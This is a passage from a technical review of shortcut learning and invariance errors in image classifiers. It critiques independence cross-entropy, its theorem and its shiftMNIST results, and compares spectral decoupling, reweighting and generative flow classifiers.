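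*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with a two-layer network that learned to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly, leaving a narrow gap between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary. The paper lists excessive invariance among the consequences, since the network can ignore changes that matter to the task.

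The paper also proves a version of the effect for very wide networks, which behave almost as linear functions of their weights. With two classes and two features that partly overlap across the training examples, strengthening the dominant feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. As a remedy, the paper replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits, which limits the response to the strong feature and lets the response to the weak one grow. In the experiment with points in a plane, this penalty restored the curved boundary. However, the paper notes that ignoring weaker features can also prevent overfitting when the training and test data share the same dominant feature.

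### Splitting the label information in two ways

The independence cross-entropy loss relies on an invertible network, so the logits and the nuisance variables z_n together contain all the input's information about the label. The chain rule of mutual information divides that total in two ways:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n)

Here I(y; z_n | z_s) is the number of bits that the nuisance variables add for someone who already knows the logits.

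If images of two equally common digits, 3 and 8, each contain a coloured dot, and the shape and the dot each identify the digit perfectly, the input holds one bit of label information. A network might put the dot in the logits and the shape in the nuisance variables. In the first equation, the logits then supply the whole bit and the nuisance variables add nothing, so cross-entropy cannot improve further. The problem appears in the second equation, where I(y; z_n) is also one bit because the shape alone identifies the digit. Something similar happened in the fully invertible RevNet, where a separate classifier could identify MNIST digits from the nuisance variables alone.

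The total I(y; x) depends on the data, not the network. So if training lowers I(y; z_n) from one bit to zero, I(y; z_s | z_n) must rise from zero to one bit. Cross-entropy training increases the label information in the logits directly. Jacobsen and colleagues proposed also increasing it indirectly, by removing label information from the nuisance variables.

### The terms of the loss

The loss adds a second network, the nuisance classifier, which takes z_n as its input and outputs a probability q for each class. With θ for the weights of the main network and φ for those of the nuisance classifier, training solves a min-max problem:

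min over θ, max over φ: average over (x, y) of [ −log p(y | z_s) + log q(y | z_n) ]

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy of the logits. The second is the log-probability that the nuisance classifier assigns to the correct label, which is its negative cross-entropy. Maximising over φ trains the nuisance classifier to predict the label from z_n. Minimising over θ trains the main network to prevent this.

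Jacobsen and colleagues also added a maximum-likelihood term, both to stabilise training and to help separate the logits from the nuisance variables:

−Σₖ log N(z_n,k ; βₖ, γₖ) − log |det J|

The first part scores each nuisance variable under a normal distribution with learned parameters βₖ and γₖ. In the second part, J is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the network scales volume around the input.

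For an invertible network, the entropy of the output equals the entropy of the input plus the average of log |det J|. Substituting this shows that the average of the maximum-likelihood term equals:

constant + I(z_s; z_n) + D − H(z_s)

D measures how far the nuisance variables are from independent normal distributions, and H(z_s) is the entropy of the logits. Reducing the term therefore discourages dependence between the logits and the nuisance variables. This is a second way to remove label information from z_n, because if the logits determine the label on the training data and z_n is independent of the logits, then z_n is also independent of the label.

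### One training step

Suppose the training image shows the digit 3. The main network turns it into logits and nuisance variables z_n. The softmax of the logits gives the correct class a probability of 0.98, so the cross-entropy is 0.02. Given z_n, the nuisance classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, so its term is log 0.9, or −0.11. Without the maximum-likelihood term, the total is −0.09.

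The nuisance classifier updates its weights to raise its probability from 0.9 towards 1. The main network then updates its weights to lower the total, using gradients that pass back through the nuisance classifier without changing it. Improving the logits could lower the total by at most 0.02, but changing z_n so that the nuisance classifier's probability falls to 0.1 would lower it by about 2.2. The network therefore has a strong training signal even though its logits already classify the image well.

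A gradient-reversal layer can combine the two updates in one pass. The layer passes its input through unchanged but multiplies the gradients by a negative number during backpropagation. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) used one in a similar min-max problem, training the second classifier to predict the attribute and the network beneath it to make that prediction harder.

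A nuisance classifier can also become confidently wrong, which is different from having no information. If it gives the correct digit a probability of 0.001, its term falls to −6.9, well below the −2.3 it would be if all ten digits had equal probability. But consistently wrong answers are informative, because another classifier could learn to correct them. Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, therefore trained the nuisance classifier towards equal probabilities for all classes, to avoid the instability that maximising its error can cause.

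Jeong and colleagues replace the invertible network with an autoencoder, whose decoder rebuilds the input from the two parts of the representation. They also limit how much information about the input the semantic part can hold. When they removed this limit, the reconstructions suggested that the network moved most of its information into that part. A penalty on label information in z_n may therefore lead the network to move much more than the label out of z_n.

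### Why a weak nuisance classifier gives false assurance

For any nuisance classifier, the following bound holds:

I(y; z_n) ≥ H(y) + average of log q(y | z_n)

The right-hand side is called a variational lower bound. Its gap from the true mutual information depends on how far the nuisance classifier's probabilities are from the true probabilities of each label given z_n. Training the classifier closes this gap.

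Training raises a lower bound on the information the logits contain about the class, which should be large, so a loose bound can only understate that information. Training also lowers a lower bound on the information the nuisance variables z_n contain about the class, which should be small, but this bound can reach zero while the information stays large. For example, with ten equally common digits, a nuisance classifier that gives every class a probability of 0.1 makes the bound exactly zero, whether z_n contains no information about the digit or all 3.32 bits.

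Elazar and Goldberg found such a gap in text classifiers. They trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while a second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict the author's race from the network's internal representation. An automatic method assigned the race labels based on location and word choice. Random guessing would be right half the time. After 50 passes through the training data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, which suggested that the information about race was gone. But a new classifier of the same design, trained on the final representations, was right 56.0% of the time on the same data and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

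The adversarial training still had some effect, since a new classifier reached 64.5% on a network trained for sentiment alone. Larger adversaries, a heavier penalty and several adversaries at once also helped somewhat, but none removed all the information. This experiment concerned race, while independence cross-entropy targets the class label in the nuisance variables, but both use the same min-max structure, so the same failure is possible.

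An adversary may also fail because it is hard to train. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), small neural networks could not beat chance on the output of a strong encoder, but a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. The paper points out that mixing examples from different groups is not enough, because a deterministic network may mix them in a way that another function can undo. For complete removal, the representation must have the same distribution in every group. For independence cross-entropy, z_n would need the same distribution for every digit.

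*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) analyses a failure that can occur even with linear layers. When the adversary's labels and the main task's labels are correlated in certain ways, the adversary can be as accurate on a clean representation as on one that still contains the unwanted features, so its accuracy cannot be used to tell them apart.

Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledged that their loss depends on a good nuisance classifier and suggested training a more powerful one afterwards as a check. If the new classifier can predict the label, the removal has failed. Otherwise, the evidence for removal is stronger, but the test still gives only a lower bound on the label information that remains. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that existing nonlinear methods offer limited guarantees of complete removal. It derives a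 guarantee from input reconstruction combined with independence, but a real network must still achieve that independence.

### The theorem and its premises

Let D be the distribution of the training data and A the distribution after a shift, such as one caused by an attack or by the removal of a cue. In its July 2020 version, the theorem has four premises:

- **Invertibility:** z_s and z_n together contain all the label information in x.
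- **Successful training:** I_D(y; z_n) = 0, so the nuisance variables contain no label information on the training distribution.
- **No new information in z_n:** I_A(y; z_n) ≤ I_D(y; z_n), so the shift does not make the nuisance variables more informative about the label.
- **No synergy:** I_A(y; z_s | z_n) ≤ I_A(y; z_s), so after the shift, knowing z_n does not make the logits more informative about the label.

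The proof takes only a few steps. Since mutual information can't be negative, successful training and the absence of new information give I_A(y; z_n) = 0. The chain rule then gives I_A(y; x) = I_A(y; z_s | z_n), and by the no-synergy premise this is at most I_A(y; z_s). The logits are a function of the input, so they can't contain more label information than the input does. The two quantities must therefore be equal:

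I_A(y; z_s) = I_A(y; x)

The March 2019 version lacked the no-synergy premise. The July 2020 version added it and included thanks to Ryota Tomioka for finding a mistake in the proof.

### Why the theorem needs the no-synergy premise

Two variables are synergistic when together they give more information about a third than the sum of what each gives alone. The standard example is exclusive or (XOR), which is 0 when two bits are equal and 1 when they differ. If the bits are independent coin flips, neither alone gives any information about their XOR, but together they determine it.

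The images with coloured dots show how this could defeat the loss. Let the shape s be 0 for a 3 and 1 for an 8, and let c be 0 for the dot that accompanies a 3 in training and 1 for the dot that accompanies an 8. The label always follows s, and c = s throughout training. Suppose the network's logits encode c and its nuisance variable is s XOR c. This network is invertible, because the logits give c, and the XOR of c with the nuisance variable gives s.

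On every training image s equals c, so the nuisance variable is always 0. Even a perfect nuisance classifier could do no better than guess, and the logits identify every digit. The two outputs are also independent on the training data, so penalising dependence between them would not help. If the colour of the dot then becomes random, there are four equally likely cases:

| True digit | Dot | Logits encode | Nuisance variable |
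|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each value of the logits now occurs equally often with a 3 and an 8, so the logits alone contain no label information. The same is true of the nuisance variable, but the two outputs together determine the digit. Every premise of the 2019 version holds, but its conclusion is false. If someone redraws a 3 as an 8 without changing the dot, only the nuisance variable changes, so the classifier still outputs 3, which is an invariance error.

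A better network could encode s in the logits and keep the same nuisance variable. Its outputs on the training images would be identical to those of the flawed network, so both would have the same loss. Their outputs would differ only on images where the shape and the dot indicated different classes.

Removing the dot causes a different failure. If c is 0 for every image, the flawed network's logits are constant and its nuisance variable equals s. The nuisance variable, which had no label information before, now has all of it, and this violates the premise of no new information. Both this premise and the no-synergy premise concern the shifted data, so no test on the training data can confirm them. The theorem rules out an encoding like XOR only if its premises hold, although a network may not easily learn such an encoding, and in real images handwriting varies and cues are rarely so perfect.

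Jeong and colleagues give a similar guarantee with the same gap. Their lemma requires that, after the shift, z_n is independent of the label and independent of z_s. The table satisfies these conditions and the lemma's other premises, but the lemma's conclusion that z_s holds all the label information is false. The last step of the proof requires z_n to be independent of the label and z_s jointly, which does not follow from independence from each separately.

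### Label information before and after the shift

The theorem's conclusion is also stronger than its proof supports. The printed statement equates the label information in the logits after the shift with the information in the original distribution, I_D(y; x), but the proof establishes equality only with the information in the shifted input, I_A(y; x).

The two differ when the shift destroys label information. Suppose the dot always identifies the digit in training, but 10% of the digits are so badly written that their shape suggests the wrong one. Before the shift, the input contains one bit of label information. After the shift makes the dot random, only the shape is informative, and the input contains about 0.53 bits. Even a network with both features in its logits can't recover the missing 0.47 bits. The printed equality therefore fails in this case, even though all four premises can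 hold.

A change in class frequencies can also make the two quantities differ. Ten equally common digits have 3.32 bits of label entropy, but two equally common digits have only one. The two quantities are equal if the input determines the label both before and after the shift and the class frequencies stay the same. Jeong and colleagues avoid this problem by explicitly assuming that the shift preserves the mutual information between input and label. This assumption is reasonable when clear digits are redrawn as other clear digits and the class frequencies stay the same, but it is less reasonable for heavy noise or blur.

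### Label information that never affects the decision

The theorem measures what an ideal observer could learn from the full list of logits, whereas the classifier uses only which one is largest.

Suppose the dot adds 5 to the gap between the logits for 3 and 8 when it suggests a 3, and subtracts 5 when it suggests an 8. The shape does the same, but with 0.1 instead of 5:

| True digit | Dot suggests | Logit for 3 minus logit for 8 | Output |
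|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5.1 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 4.9 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | −4.9 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | −5.1 | 8 |

The four gaps are all different, so an observer who knows the code can always identify the true digit from the logits. But the sign of the gap depends only on the dot, so the classifier is right half the time when the dot's colour is random. If someone redraws a 3 as an 8 without changing the dot, the network's probability for 3 falls only from 99.4% to 99.3%.

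A network can even store the shape where it has no effect on the output probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. If the network adds 1 to both logits for a 3 and subtracts 1 from both for an 8, the logits contain the shape, so the nuisance variables can omit it. The nuisance classifier then cannot recover the shape from those variables, and the ordinary cross-entropy does not reward the network for using the stored shape in its decision.

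## What independence cross-entropy achieved in experiments

Jacobsen and colleagues tested independence cross-entropy on MNIST and on two versions of MNIST with an added clue to the class. They trained fully invertible RevNets with ordinary cross-entropy and with the new loss, keeping the architecture and settings the same. The new loss did not lower accuracy on ordinary digits, and it made the networks rely less on the added clues. However, the nuisance variables still held at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits of label information, although the theorem assumes they hold none. The new loss adds both a nuisance classifier and a maximum-likelihood term, and Jacobsen and colleagues did not report results for either alone.

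### Accuracy and interpolations on MNIST

After training each network, Jacobsen and colleagues measured how well its logits identified the digit and how well a separate classifier could identify it from the nuisance variables alone.

| Error on MNIST | Cross-entropy | Independence cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Logits, test images | 0.39% | 0.38% |
| Logits, training images | 0.00% | 0.37% |
| Nuisance variables, test images | 0.34% | 27.70% |
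| Nuisance variables, training images | 0.00% | 40.21% |

The two losses differ in test error by one image in 10,000. Jacobsen and colleagues interpret the smaller gap between training and test error as a sign of less overfitting, but the network was no more accurate on new images.

Another experiment repeated metameric sampling, this time moving the nuisance variables in a straight line from one image's values to a second image's. With standard cross-entropy, the picture again turned into the second image's digit, whereas with independence cross-entropy the digit changed style but kept its identity. This is the most direct evidence that the loss reduces excessive invariance, but it is a figure of sample images, with no human labels or count of failures.

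With its 27.70% error, the nuisance classifier identifies almost three digits in four from the nuisance variables alone, which seems to conflict with the interpolations. Suppose the first image is a 3 and the second an 8. The final picture has the logits of the 3 and exactly the nuisance variables of the 8, so the nuisance classifier gives the picture and the 8 the same label. That label is usually 8, yet the picture still looks like a 3. If the samples are typical, the nuisance classifier must be using properties that correlate with the digit but that people do not use to recognise it.

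### How much label information remained

Jacobsen and colleagues concluded from the 27.70% error that they had removed most of the label information from the nuisance variables. But random guessing among ten equally common digits would give an error of 90%, so a large amount of label information remained. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on that amount.

Suppose a classifier that reads only z_n has an error rate of e. Someone who sees its answer needs at most h(e) bits on average to learn whether the answer is right. If it is wrong, finding the true digit among the other nine takes at most log₂ 9 bits. Therefore:

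H(y|z_n) ≤ h(e) + e · log₂ 9

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

For e = 0.277, the first term is 0.85 bits and the second is 0.277 × 3.17, or 0.88 bits. The remaining uncertainty is at most 1.73 bits, so:

I(y; z_n) ≥ 3.32 − (0.85 + 0.88) ≈ 1.59 bits

At least 48% of the label information was therefore still in the nuisance variables. The same calculation gives at least 3.28 bits for the cross-entropy network, from its 0.34% error, so nearly all the label information was in these variables before the new loss was applied. The new loss removed at most about 1.73 bits, or 52%, and only if the classifier's mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits and no better classifier could extract more from z_n. Classifiers don't confuse handwritten digits evenly, since a 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0, so the loss probably removed less than half.

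Even the higher error on the training images, 40.21%, implies at least 1.08 bits of label information. The theorem assumes there is none, so it does not explain the improvements that Jacobsen and colleagues measured.

### The shiftMNIST benchmark

Jacobsen and colleagues created two versions of the shiftMNIST benchmark. In the binary version, each training image has one extra pixel on its left border, and the pixel's position identifies the digit. The test images lack this pixel but are otherwise unchanged. In the textured version, each digit has a background cut from its own type of texture during training, while the test images pair digits and textures at random. A network that reads only the texture would have a test error of about 90%.

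| Training | One-pixel code: training error | One-pixel code: test error | Texture: training error | Texture: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 0.00% | 73.80% | 0.00% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 0.00% | 57.09% | 0.18% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 0.02% | 34.73% | 0.53% | 59.99% |

The paper's headline improvements, about 38 points for the one-pixel code and 28 for texture, compare the last row with the ResNet, which differs in both architecture and loss. (The paper reports 38.33 for the first, but its error rates give 39.07.) On the same invertible architecture, the new loss lowered the error by 22.4 points for the one-pixel code and 13.7 for texture. Slightly more than half of the texture improvement therefore came from changing the architecture.

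Both improvements are substantial, but the network still relied heavily on the clues. It misclassified 34.73% of the digits when a single pixel was missing, compared with 0.38% after training on ordinary MNIST. Jacobsen and colleagues state that removing or randomising the clue rules out synergy between the clue and the digit, which would satisfy one of the theorem's premises. The earlier example with coloured dots shows that randomising the clue does not guarantee this, because synergy appeared there when the dot became random.

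The size of the failure also depends on how much the digits vary. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, repeated the one-pixel experiment with a ResNet-20, averaging over five training runs, and again the network could not classify digits accurately without the pixel. They then trained only on the digits closest to their class average. As the digits became more alike, accuracy without the pixel rose, and accuracy on images containing only the pixel fell. In their other experiments, networks relied more on features that covered more pixels and varied less within a class. The one-pixel code covers very little of the image, but it is identical in every image of a class, whereas handwriting varies.

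Shen, Li and Liu (2019), in *Learning to Find Correlated Features by Maximizing Information Flow*, tried a different loss on the textured version. It rewarded an ordinary convolutional network for keeping the mutual information between neighbouring layers high, so that the network would discard less of the digit. Accuracy on the digits rose from 12.44% to 54.54%, compared with the 40.01% that Jacobsen and colleagues had reported for independence cross-entropy. However, Shen and colleagues chose that version of their network using validation images with random textures, which show directly whether the network has learned the digits. When they instead chose the version that was best at recognising textures, its accuracy on digits was 31.78%.

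Shen and colleagues also point out that the training data doesn't indicate that the digit is the real class and the texture only a clue. A network that gave both equal weight would be right about half the time on either task, so they expect an error of about 50% at best. The 59.99% error is within about 10 percentage points of that limit.

### What remained untested, and a larger-scale successor

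Independent tests of the loss are hard to find. Wolff and Wolff reproduced the failure but did not try the loss, and Shen and colleagues quoted the published result without rerunning it. Jacobsen and colleagues trained their ImageNet network only with cross-entropy, so they did not show that the new loss works on photographs. They also did not attack the network trained with the new loss using norm-bounded perturbations, which would have shown whether reducing invariance errors increased sensitivity errors. The human-labelled MNIST images of Tramèr and colleagues did not yet exist, so there is no measured rate of invariance errors, in the strict sense, for a network trained with this loss.

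The autoencoder method of Jeong and colleagues, which also trains a nuisance classifier, is the closest successor and has been tried on larger datasets. It lowered the test error on CIFAR-10 from 6.08% to 4.97%, and the average error on copies of the test images with added noise, fog and similar corruptions from 16.0% to 12.3%. Corruptions don't change the true label, so these results concern sensitivity errors.

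On ImageNet, the method had little effect on ordinary accuracy. The error stayed at 25.1% for a small vision transformer and rose from 21.8% to 21.9% for a larger one. Tests with altered backgrounds are the nearest equivalent to shiftMNIST. When objects appeared on the background of a random class, the small transformer's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 80.5%. When the images contained only background, the share it still assigned to the original class fell from 20.3% to 17.8%. This background-only test is close to a test for invariance errors, because the object that gave the image its label is gone.

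Jeong and colleagues repeated the swap of nuisance variables on CIFAR-10. With DisenIB, an earlier method, exchanging the nuisance parts of two images could change the reconstructed picture completely. DisenIB trains its decoder to rebuild the image from the nuisance part and the true label, so the semantic part can leave out most of what identifies the object. Jeong and colleagues' decoder uses both the semantic and nuisance parts, and in their samples the swap no longer had this effect, though they too judged the pictures by eye.

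### Penalising large logits

Other researchers have looked for losses that work on ordinary networks without a nuisance classifier. The remedy in *Gradient Starvation*, a penalty on squared logits called spectral decoupling, is the simplest:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2) · (sum of squared logits)

The paper reports a test of spectral decoupling on Colored MNIST, where the task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The experimenters flip a quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Colour predicts it 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% in testing. Spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. According to the paper, this result depends on tuning the method on the test environment.

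The penalised network had still learned to use colour. On blank coloured images it did as badly as the standard network, with 9.4% accuracy, but it was less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when a digit was present. This addresses the problem described earlier, in which the logits contain the shape but the clue contributes fifty times as much to the decision.

The CelebA task was to classify hair in celebrity photographs as blond or dark. Only 0.85% of the training images show blond men, so gender is a misleading clue to their hair color. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%.

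Much of that gain disappears against a better-tuned baseline. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, tuned the learning rate and weight decay of both methods on validation images with group labels. Ordinary cross-entropy then reached 72.8% accuracy on the worst group and spectral decoupling reached 81.4%, an improvement of 8.6 points instead of 43. When they tuned without group labels, the figures were 57.5% and 70.3%. Each figure averages only two training runs, but the penalty also helped on their other two datasets, bird photographs and online comments.

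Puli and colleagues also explain the penalty's success differently. An example's margin is its label (+1 or −1) times the network's output, so a large margin means a confident correct answer. They trained a linear classifier on points with one coordinate of ±1 that always matched the label, one of ±10 that matched it 90% of the time, and 298 coordinates of noise. A weight of 0.1 on the larger coordinate contributes as much to the margin as a weight of 1 on the reliable one. Cross-entropy training tends towards the smallest weights that give every training example a sufficient margin, so the classifier relied mostly on the larger coordinate and used the noise to memorise the exceptions. It classified every training point correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on data where the larger coordinate matched the label only 10% of the time.

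Requiring equal margins prevents this. Suppose the reliable coordinate contributes a to the margin, and the misleading one contributes b when it matches the label and −b when it does not. The margins are then a + b and a − b, which are equal only if b is zero. A penalty on squared logits makes margins more equal by discouraging very large ones. Puli and colleagues note that an assumption behind the gradient-starvation theory fails in this example, although spectral decoupling still works.

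### Naming the clue in advance

If the experimenter knows what the misleading clue is, training can target it directly. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this with nuisance-randomized distillation. Here "nuisance" means a known feature, such as the background of a photograph, rather than the unused outputs of an invertible network.

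The method first reweights the training examples so that the clue no longer predicts the label. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and 90% of each appear on their usual background. A waterbird on water gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The network then learns a representation that predicts the label on the reweighted data, with a penalty if the label and the representation together contain information about the clue. Testing each separately for independence from the clue can miss XOR-like combinations of the two.

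In each of the following tests, the relationship between clue and label was reversed after training:

| Data | Clue given to the method | Reversed data, standard → new method | Data like the training set, standard → new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits 0 and 1 | Colour | 10% → 75% | 90% → 75% |
| Waterbirds and landbirds | Border of the photograph | 66% → 83% | 91% → 85% |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | Border of the X-ray | 37% → 61% | 89% → 75% |

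The fall in the last column is partly unavoidable, because a clue that predicts the label in the training data improves accuracy there. For the coloured digits, 75% is the highest accuracy any classifier can achieve without using colour. Independence cross-entropy doesn't require anyone to identify the clue, which is an advantage when nobody knows what the network relies on.

### Clues that are never wrong

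The results for these later losses are not directly comparable with those on shiftMNIST. Colored MNIST, CelebA and the bird photographs all include training examples that contradict the clue, such as blond men or waterbirds on land. In shiftMNIST, the pixel or texture indicates the correct label for every training image. A network that uses only the clue can give every image the same margin, so encouraging equal margins does not favour using the digit's shape. Reweighting cannot help either, because there are no contradicting images to give more weight. Spectral decoupling might still help by changing the course of training, as it did for the points in a plane.

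Recent work also relies largely on contradicting examples. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) mixes the internal representations of typical examples with those of same-class examples that lack the misleading pattern. This improved accuracy on the unusual examples in several language tasks without lowering it on the typical ones. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) compares thirteen methods on MNIST digits with a bright marker in the corner, a design close to the one-pixel code. But the marker matches the label in only about 85% of training images, so contradicting images are available.

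The fading gradient that causes gradient starvation can even be useful when some training examples contradict the shortcut. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that these few examples gain influence as the examples that fit the shortcut lose it, and that in capable models this can be enough to overcome the preference for the simpler feature.

More data does not necessarily solve the problem when the clue is perfect. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of the model and the training labels. On this account, a network moves from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature only when doing so shortens the description of the labels by more than it lengthens the description of the model. In shiftMNIST, the clue already determines every training label, so learning the digit's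 shape would not shorten the description of the labels, however many images of the same kind were added.

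## Generative classifiers, which must account for the whole input

A generative classifier might cope better with clues that are never wrong, because it learns what the inputs of each class look like, including a digit's shape, even when a clue already identifies the class. Researchers have built such classifiers from flow models, autoencoders and diffusion models, and have mostly tested them on noise, unfamiliar inputs and distribution shift, where the test data differ from the training data. ABS, an MNIST classifier, appears to be the only one with published scores on images that people had altered to change the correct label. It agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

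### Deciding by Bayes' rule

An ordinary classifier, also called discriminative, learns p(y|x), the probability of each class given the input. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of the input among all inputs of class y, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ_c p(x|c) p(c)

If the classes are equally common, the classifier picks the class with the highest p(x|y). Training minimises the average of −log p(x|y), which is the number of bits the model uses to encode an input, given its class.

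In the earlier example, 3s and 8s are equally common, and each has a coloured dot that always matches the digit. An ordinary classifier that uses only the dot has a cross-entropy of zero. Suppose a generative model instead treats shape and dot as independent given the class, so that p(x|y) = p(dot|y) · p(shape|y). If it learns only the dot, it gives each shape a probability of ½, and the negative log-likelihood is one bit per image. Learning which shape belongs to which class removes that bit, even though the dot already predicts the label.

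This does not guarantee the right output. Suppose the model gives a matching dot and a matching shape a probability of 0.99 each, and someone redraws a 3 as an 8 without changing the dot. The two classes then tie at 0.99 × 0.01. A tie is still better than the ordinary classifier's answer, which is 3 with full confidence.

A more flexible model can avoid linking the shape to the class by learning p(dot|y) · p(shape|dot), which also describes every training image perfectly. The second factor is the same for both classes and cancels in Bayes' rule, so the dot alone determines the predicted class. If the dot is wrong in 10% of training images, this solution adds 0.47 bits per image to the loss. But relying only on the dot adds the same amount to an ordinary classifier's cross-entropy. The best achievable loss therefore gives the generative approach no advantage if the model is flexible enough,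 and any advantage must come from how training proceeds or from limited data.

### Why irrelevant pixels can dominate

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, split the training loss into two terms:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the image without knowing its class, and the second is ordinary cross-entropy. With ten classes, the second term is at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, for a model that ignores the class completely. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values at about 3.5 bits each, so the first term exceeds 10,000 bits. The class accounts for about 0.03% of the total.

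The same imbalance can distort decisions, because every pixel contributes to log p(x|y). Suppose someone turns a 3 into an 8 by editing 20 pixels, each of which then favours 8 by one unit. In a perfect model, the other 764 pixels would favour neither class. If small errors in the model make each of those pixels favour 3 by 0.03 units, they add up to 22.9 units, which outweighs the 20 units for 8, and the classifier still outputs 3.

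Fetaya and colleagues trained flow models with one normal distribution per class in the output space. With only the likelihood loss, accuracy was 96.9% on MNIST but 56.8% on CIFAR-10. Adding a classification loss raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 83.2%. Even then, the gap between a test image's likelihood under the correct label and under the best wrong label was much smaller than the variation in likelihood between images.

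Another test used blends of two images from different classes. A good model of the data should assign the blends low likelihood. On MNIST, the likelihood stayed above the threshold for a real image throughout the blend for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, it did so for all 1,179 pairs, and the blends scored slightly higher on average than real images. These blends are not invariance errors, since the predicted class changed smoothly from one image to the other, but they undermine the hope that a generative classifier will flag an altered image as unlike any class.

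To find the cause, Fetaya and colleagues put MNIST digits on backgrounds cut from CIFAR-10 photographs. A model trained with the added classification loss still classified 98% of these images correctly, but its likelihoods for blends followed the same pattern as on CIFAR-10. The digits were as easy to tell apart as before, so the irrelevant detail in the backgrounds was the cause.

A generative classifier can fit the data almost perfectly and still make both sensitivity and invariance errors. In one theoretical example, a small share of class 0 lies inside a ball of radius 1, and the rest lies in a thin shell around it. Most of class 1 lies much further out, and an even smaller share of it lies inside the ball, so an input inside the ball most likely belongs to class 0. The model spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the shell. In 1,000 dimensions, with a shell 0.1 thick, the ball makes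 up less than 10⁻⁴¹ of that volume. The model therefore gives class 0 almost no probability inside the ball and outputs class 1 there. This barely affects the fit to the data because so few inputs fall inside the ball. However, almost half of all inputs lie in the shell, and moving one of them inwards by at most 0.1 causes a sensitivity error. Moving an input of class 1 into the ball causes an invariance error, but the input must move much further.

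### The information-bottleneck loss

Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, gave the class more weight. Their loss for a flow model is:

loss = L_X − β · L_Y

L_X = average of [ −log Σ_c p(c) N(z; μ_c) − log |det J| ]

L_Y = average of log [ p(y) N(z; μ_y) / Σ_c p(c) N(z; μ_c) ]

Here z is the network's output, N(z; μ_c) is a normal distribution around a learned centre for class c, and J is the matrix of derivatives, as in the maximum-likelihood term of independence cross-entropy. L_X is the description length of an image when its class is not given, and L_Y is the average log-probability of the correct class.

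The name comes from the information bottleneck, a principle that trades information about the input against information about the label. An invertible network keeps all the information about its input, so Ardizzone and colleagues add a little noise to the image to make that information finite. After they drop a constant, this term becomes the usual likelihood loss for images, L_X.

When β is 1, the two sums over classes cancel, leaving −log p(x|y) plus a constant. This loss pulls each image towards the centre of its own class but doesn't push it away from the other centres, so the centres tend to collapse together. Ardizzone and colleagues preferred a β equal to the number of input values, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. With that β, the loss is almost exactly the combined loss that Fetaya and colleagues had used.

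| Training on CIFAR-10 | Classification error | Bits per input value |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, plain class likelihood (β = 1) | 61.75% | 4.81 |
| Flow, plain class likelihood with fixed centres | 40.04% | 4.83 |
| Flow, information-bottleneck loss (β = 3,072) | 10.27% | 5.25 |
| Flow, class term L_Y only | 8.72% | 17.27 |
| Invertible network, ordinary cross-entropy | 9.22% | not applicable |
| ResNet, ordinary cross-entropy | 6.51% | not applicable |

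The generative model was about one percentage point less accurate than an invertible network trained in the ordinary way, and almost four points less accurate than a ResNet. But its confidence matched its accuracy much better than the ResNet's did.

Ardizzone and colleagues did not test label-changing edits, but they generated images from each class to see what the model had learned. For frogs, the model produced only textures, and they concluded that it recognised frogs by texture alone. Accounting for the whole input had apparently not led it to learn a frog's shape. This is uncertain, however, because a generative classifier can produce poor samples and still classify well. For example, mixing the same unrelated distribution equally into every class spoils the samples but leaves the ranking of equally common classes unchanged.

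### ABS on the human-labelled digits

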